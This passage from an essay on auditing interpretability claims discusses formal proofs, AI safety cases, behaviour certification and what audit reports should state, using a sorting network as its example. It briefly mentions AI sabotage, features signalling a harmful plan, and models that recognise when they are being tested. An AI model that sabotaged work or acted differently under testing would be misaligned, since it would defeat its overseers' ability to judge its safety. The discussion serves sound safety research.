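Saving computation matters more as the task grows. By the researchers' formulas, adding a fifth number to the lists would multiply the computation needed to check them all by about 80, but would increase the computation for the 95.3 per cent proof by only about 60 per cent. In larger networks, however, small errors in the explanation compound. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the calculation at once, the worst possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. Some of their proofs guaranteed only about one right answer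 in 300,000.

These networks had one layer and did one toy task. Newer methods offer narrower guarantees for other networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes circuits that provably agree with an image model throughout a region of inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes circuits that provably stay stable within stated limits, but warns that people may mistake such a certificate for a complete account of the model. A proof also needs an exact definition of success. It is easy to write "outputs the largest number" as a formula, but nobody knows how to do this for "never misleads its user".

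### Interpretability in a safety case

Even a perfect account of a model's internals would not show that the model is safe to use, because safety also depends on what the model can access and who is monitoring it. A safety case considers all of these together. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) defines one as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. It distinguishes arguments from inability (the model couldn't cause the harm), control (safeguards would stop it), trustworthiness (the model would behave well even though it could do harm) and deference (relying on the judgement of trusted AI advisers).

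Interpretability could contribute most to trustworthiness. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* summarises a post in which Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched three safety cases, one of them based on interpretability. In that one, developers would look for "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, and withdraw the model if these became active more than a handful of times in use. Grosse wrote that none of the three sketches "fully succeeds" in addressing the risk of sabotage.

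*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* asks how anyone would find these features, since automatic labelling needs examples of a feature being active and these should almost never be active in ordinary use. The tests with artificial data seem to strengthen this objection, because sparse autoencoders recovered mostly common features in them.

Little of the literature on safety cases so far deals with interpretability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which classifies the kinds of evidence these cases use, lists six core sources for evidence about mechanisms and more than two dozen for evidence about behaviour.

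Auditors can borrow a useful habit from safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends listing "defeaters", the reasons why the evidence might not support the claim. For the sorting network, one defeater is that the circuit may not have enough rounds to finish sorting. If the inspectors had listed this, they would have known which test to run next.

A full safety case takes a lot of work. Anthropic prepared one as a pilot, on the risk that its models at the time might act against their developers' intentions, and said it knew of no other complete example from a leading developer. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the analysis of Claude Opus 4 took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The 60-page report covered nine representative routes to catastrophic harm.

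### Certifying behaviour instead

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that people should certify what a model does without worrying about how it does it. Users would write a contract that states the kind of input, the task and what counts as success. They would then collect behaviour certificates, which are any evidence about how the model behaves, such as test results or proofs, and estimate the chance that it will fulfil the contract. Shen points out that doctors rely on heart monitors without knowing how they work, and concludes that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while understanding its internals is neither necessary nor sufficient.

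This is convincing when testers can obtain the inputs they care about. Someone who wants to know whether the network sorts lists of 200 should give it lists of 200. But Shen accepts that some contracts can't be tested this way, because nobody can sample the inputs in advance or define the task precisely. Testers then have to infer what the model will do from its behaviour elsewhere, as the inspectors had to. That inference is even less reliable if the model recognises when it is being tested.

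Evidence about internals can help in such cases, and Shen concedes that it may need less data and work better with vague contracts. The two approaches also overlap, because auditors who use a mechanism to correctly predict behaviour on new inputs have produced a behaviour certificate.

### What an audit report should state

A reader needs the following information to judge which of the six claims an audit supports:

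- the inputs tested, and how the auditors chose them;
- the mechanism's coverage on those inputs, and what they know about the remainder;
- how often the same search "finds" the mechanism in networks with random parameters and in networks that work differently, and which rival explanations remain;
- the predictions they wrote down before testing, including those that failed, and how well someone could have predicted the results without looking inside;
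- the tool's detection and false-alarm rates on planted cases;
- the changes that would make the findings expire, such as retraining the model or giving it new tools.

Most of these items have published sources. Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, so they ask researchers to report its scope, remaining error and uncertainty, along with a comparison with random networks. If several explanations fit equally well, they want researchers to report all of them. Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist covering what the researchers measured, which alternatives they haven't ruled out, and where the claim stops applying. The protocol from Barez and colleagues adds checks on whether a finding holds under a new random seed and whether the explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour. Biderman and colleagues call for written predictions.

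The list is a synthesis, as are its last two items in their present form. Planted cases come from the auditing games, which used them to compare tools and teams. The expiry condition responds to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which objects that AI safety cases seldom consider risks over a system's whole life. Training can change a mechanism without visibly changing accuracy, as it did in one of the name-completion models. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which the overall method stayed the same during training while the neurons carrying it out kept changing. A description of the method might therefore remain true after retraining even if a monitor attached to particular neurons had stopped working.

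There is still no standard way to audit interpretability experiments, as Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Barez and colleagues, who cite that paper, also call for standardised evaluation. Barez is an author of both papers and of the one by Biderman and colleagues, so these calls are not independent. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers would post replications, failures and criticisms, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. They cite a precedent in biology, where researchers agreed in 2001 on the minimum details to report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and an auditor could indeed complete every item above using uninformative inputs.

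### An overstated conclusion, rewritten

Suppose the inspectors of the sorting network had ended their report like this:

> The network sorts by bubble sort, which has been mathematically proven correct. Users can rely on the network to sort lists of numbers.

With some invented results, a supported version might read:

> We tested 1,000 random lists of up to 20 different whole numbers. With the swapping circuit disabled, the network no longer sorted 900 of them correctly. We looked for a second mechanism that might sort the other 100 and found none. However, the same search missed 14 of 40 mechanisms that colleagues had planted, and reported one in 4 of 40 networks that had none. Our search for the swapping circuit also wrongly reported it in 3 of 100 random networks and in 12 of 100 networks that sort in another way. The network has 24 layers and moves each number at most one place per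 layer, so we predicted that it would sort lists of 24 items and fail on random lists of 200. It sorted 996 of 1,000 lists of 24 and none of 1,000 lists of 200. We did not test lists with repeated numbers. These findings no longer apply if anyone retrains or compresses the network.

The longer version is less reassuring but much more useful. It includes a warning about long lists, where the short version would have misled users, and a note that nobody has checked repeated numbers. It also supports a claim about new inputs, even though the network fails on some of them.

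### Whether the standard is too strict

A team needs to meet only the demands that its claim requires, which answers the objection that hardly any team could meet them all. A team that has only disabled a circuit can publish that result and say that the circuit affects the output on the inputs it tested. The proposal by Méloux and colleagues exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses.

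Some of the controls also take little computation. Méloux and colleagues note that several of their comparisons need at most one extra run of the model on each input, and that researchers can reuse activity they have already recorded. Planting behaviours takes more resources, but many teams can share one set of altered models, as they can with AuditBench. Barez and colleagues concede that running all their checks on a large model may be too expensive, especially the checks that involve human participants.

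The objection is right about the strongest claims, because nobody can currently rule out that other mechanisms matter in a leading company's newest model, however much they spend. Lowering the standard wouldn't change that. A developer who needs the model to be safe would have to rely on other safeguards, such as restricting what it can access.

Critics can also fairly object that behavioural tests have the same gap. If a network sorts 1,000 random lists without a mistake, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3 per cent of lists drawn in the same way, but they have learned almost nothing about lists drawn differently. Behavioural testers should therefore also report their inputs, their detection rates and the changes after which their results would no longer apply.

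One advantage of a behavioural test is that it needs no theory about the network. Seeing the network sort a particular list of 200 numbers shows that it can sort that list, whatever its circuits look like. The difficulty is choosing which lists to try, and knowing a mechanism can help with that even when it justifies no extra trust. Someone testing random lists of 30 might see the network sort many of them. An inspector who knew that each number can move at most 24 places would try a list with the smallest number last, because that number would have to move 29 places.
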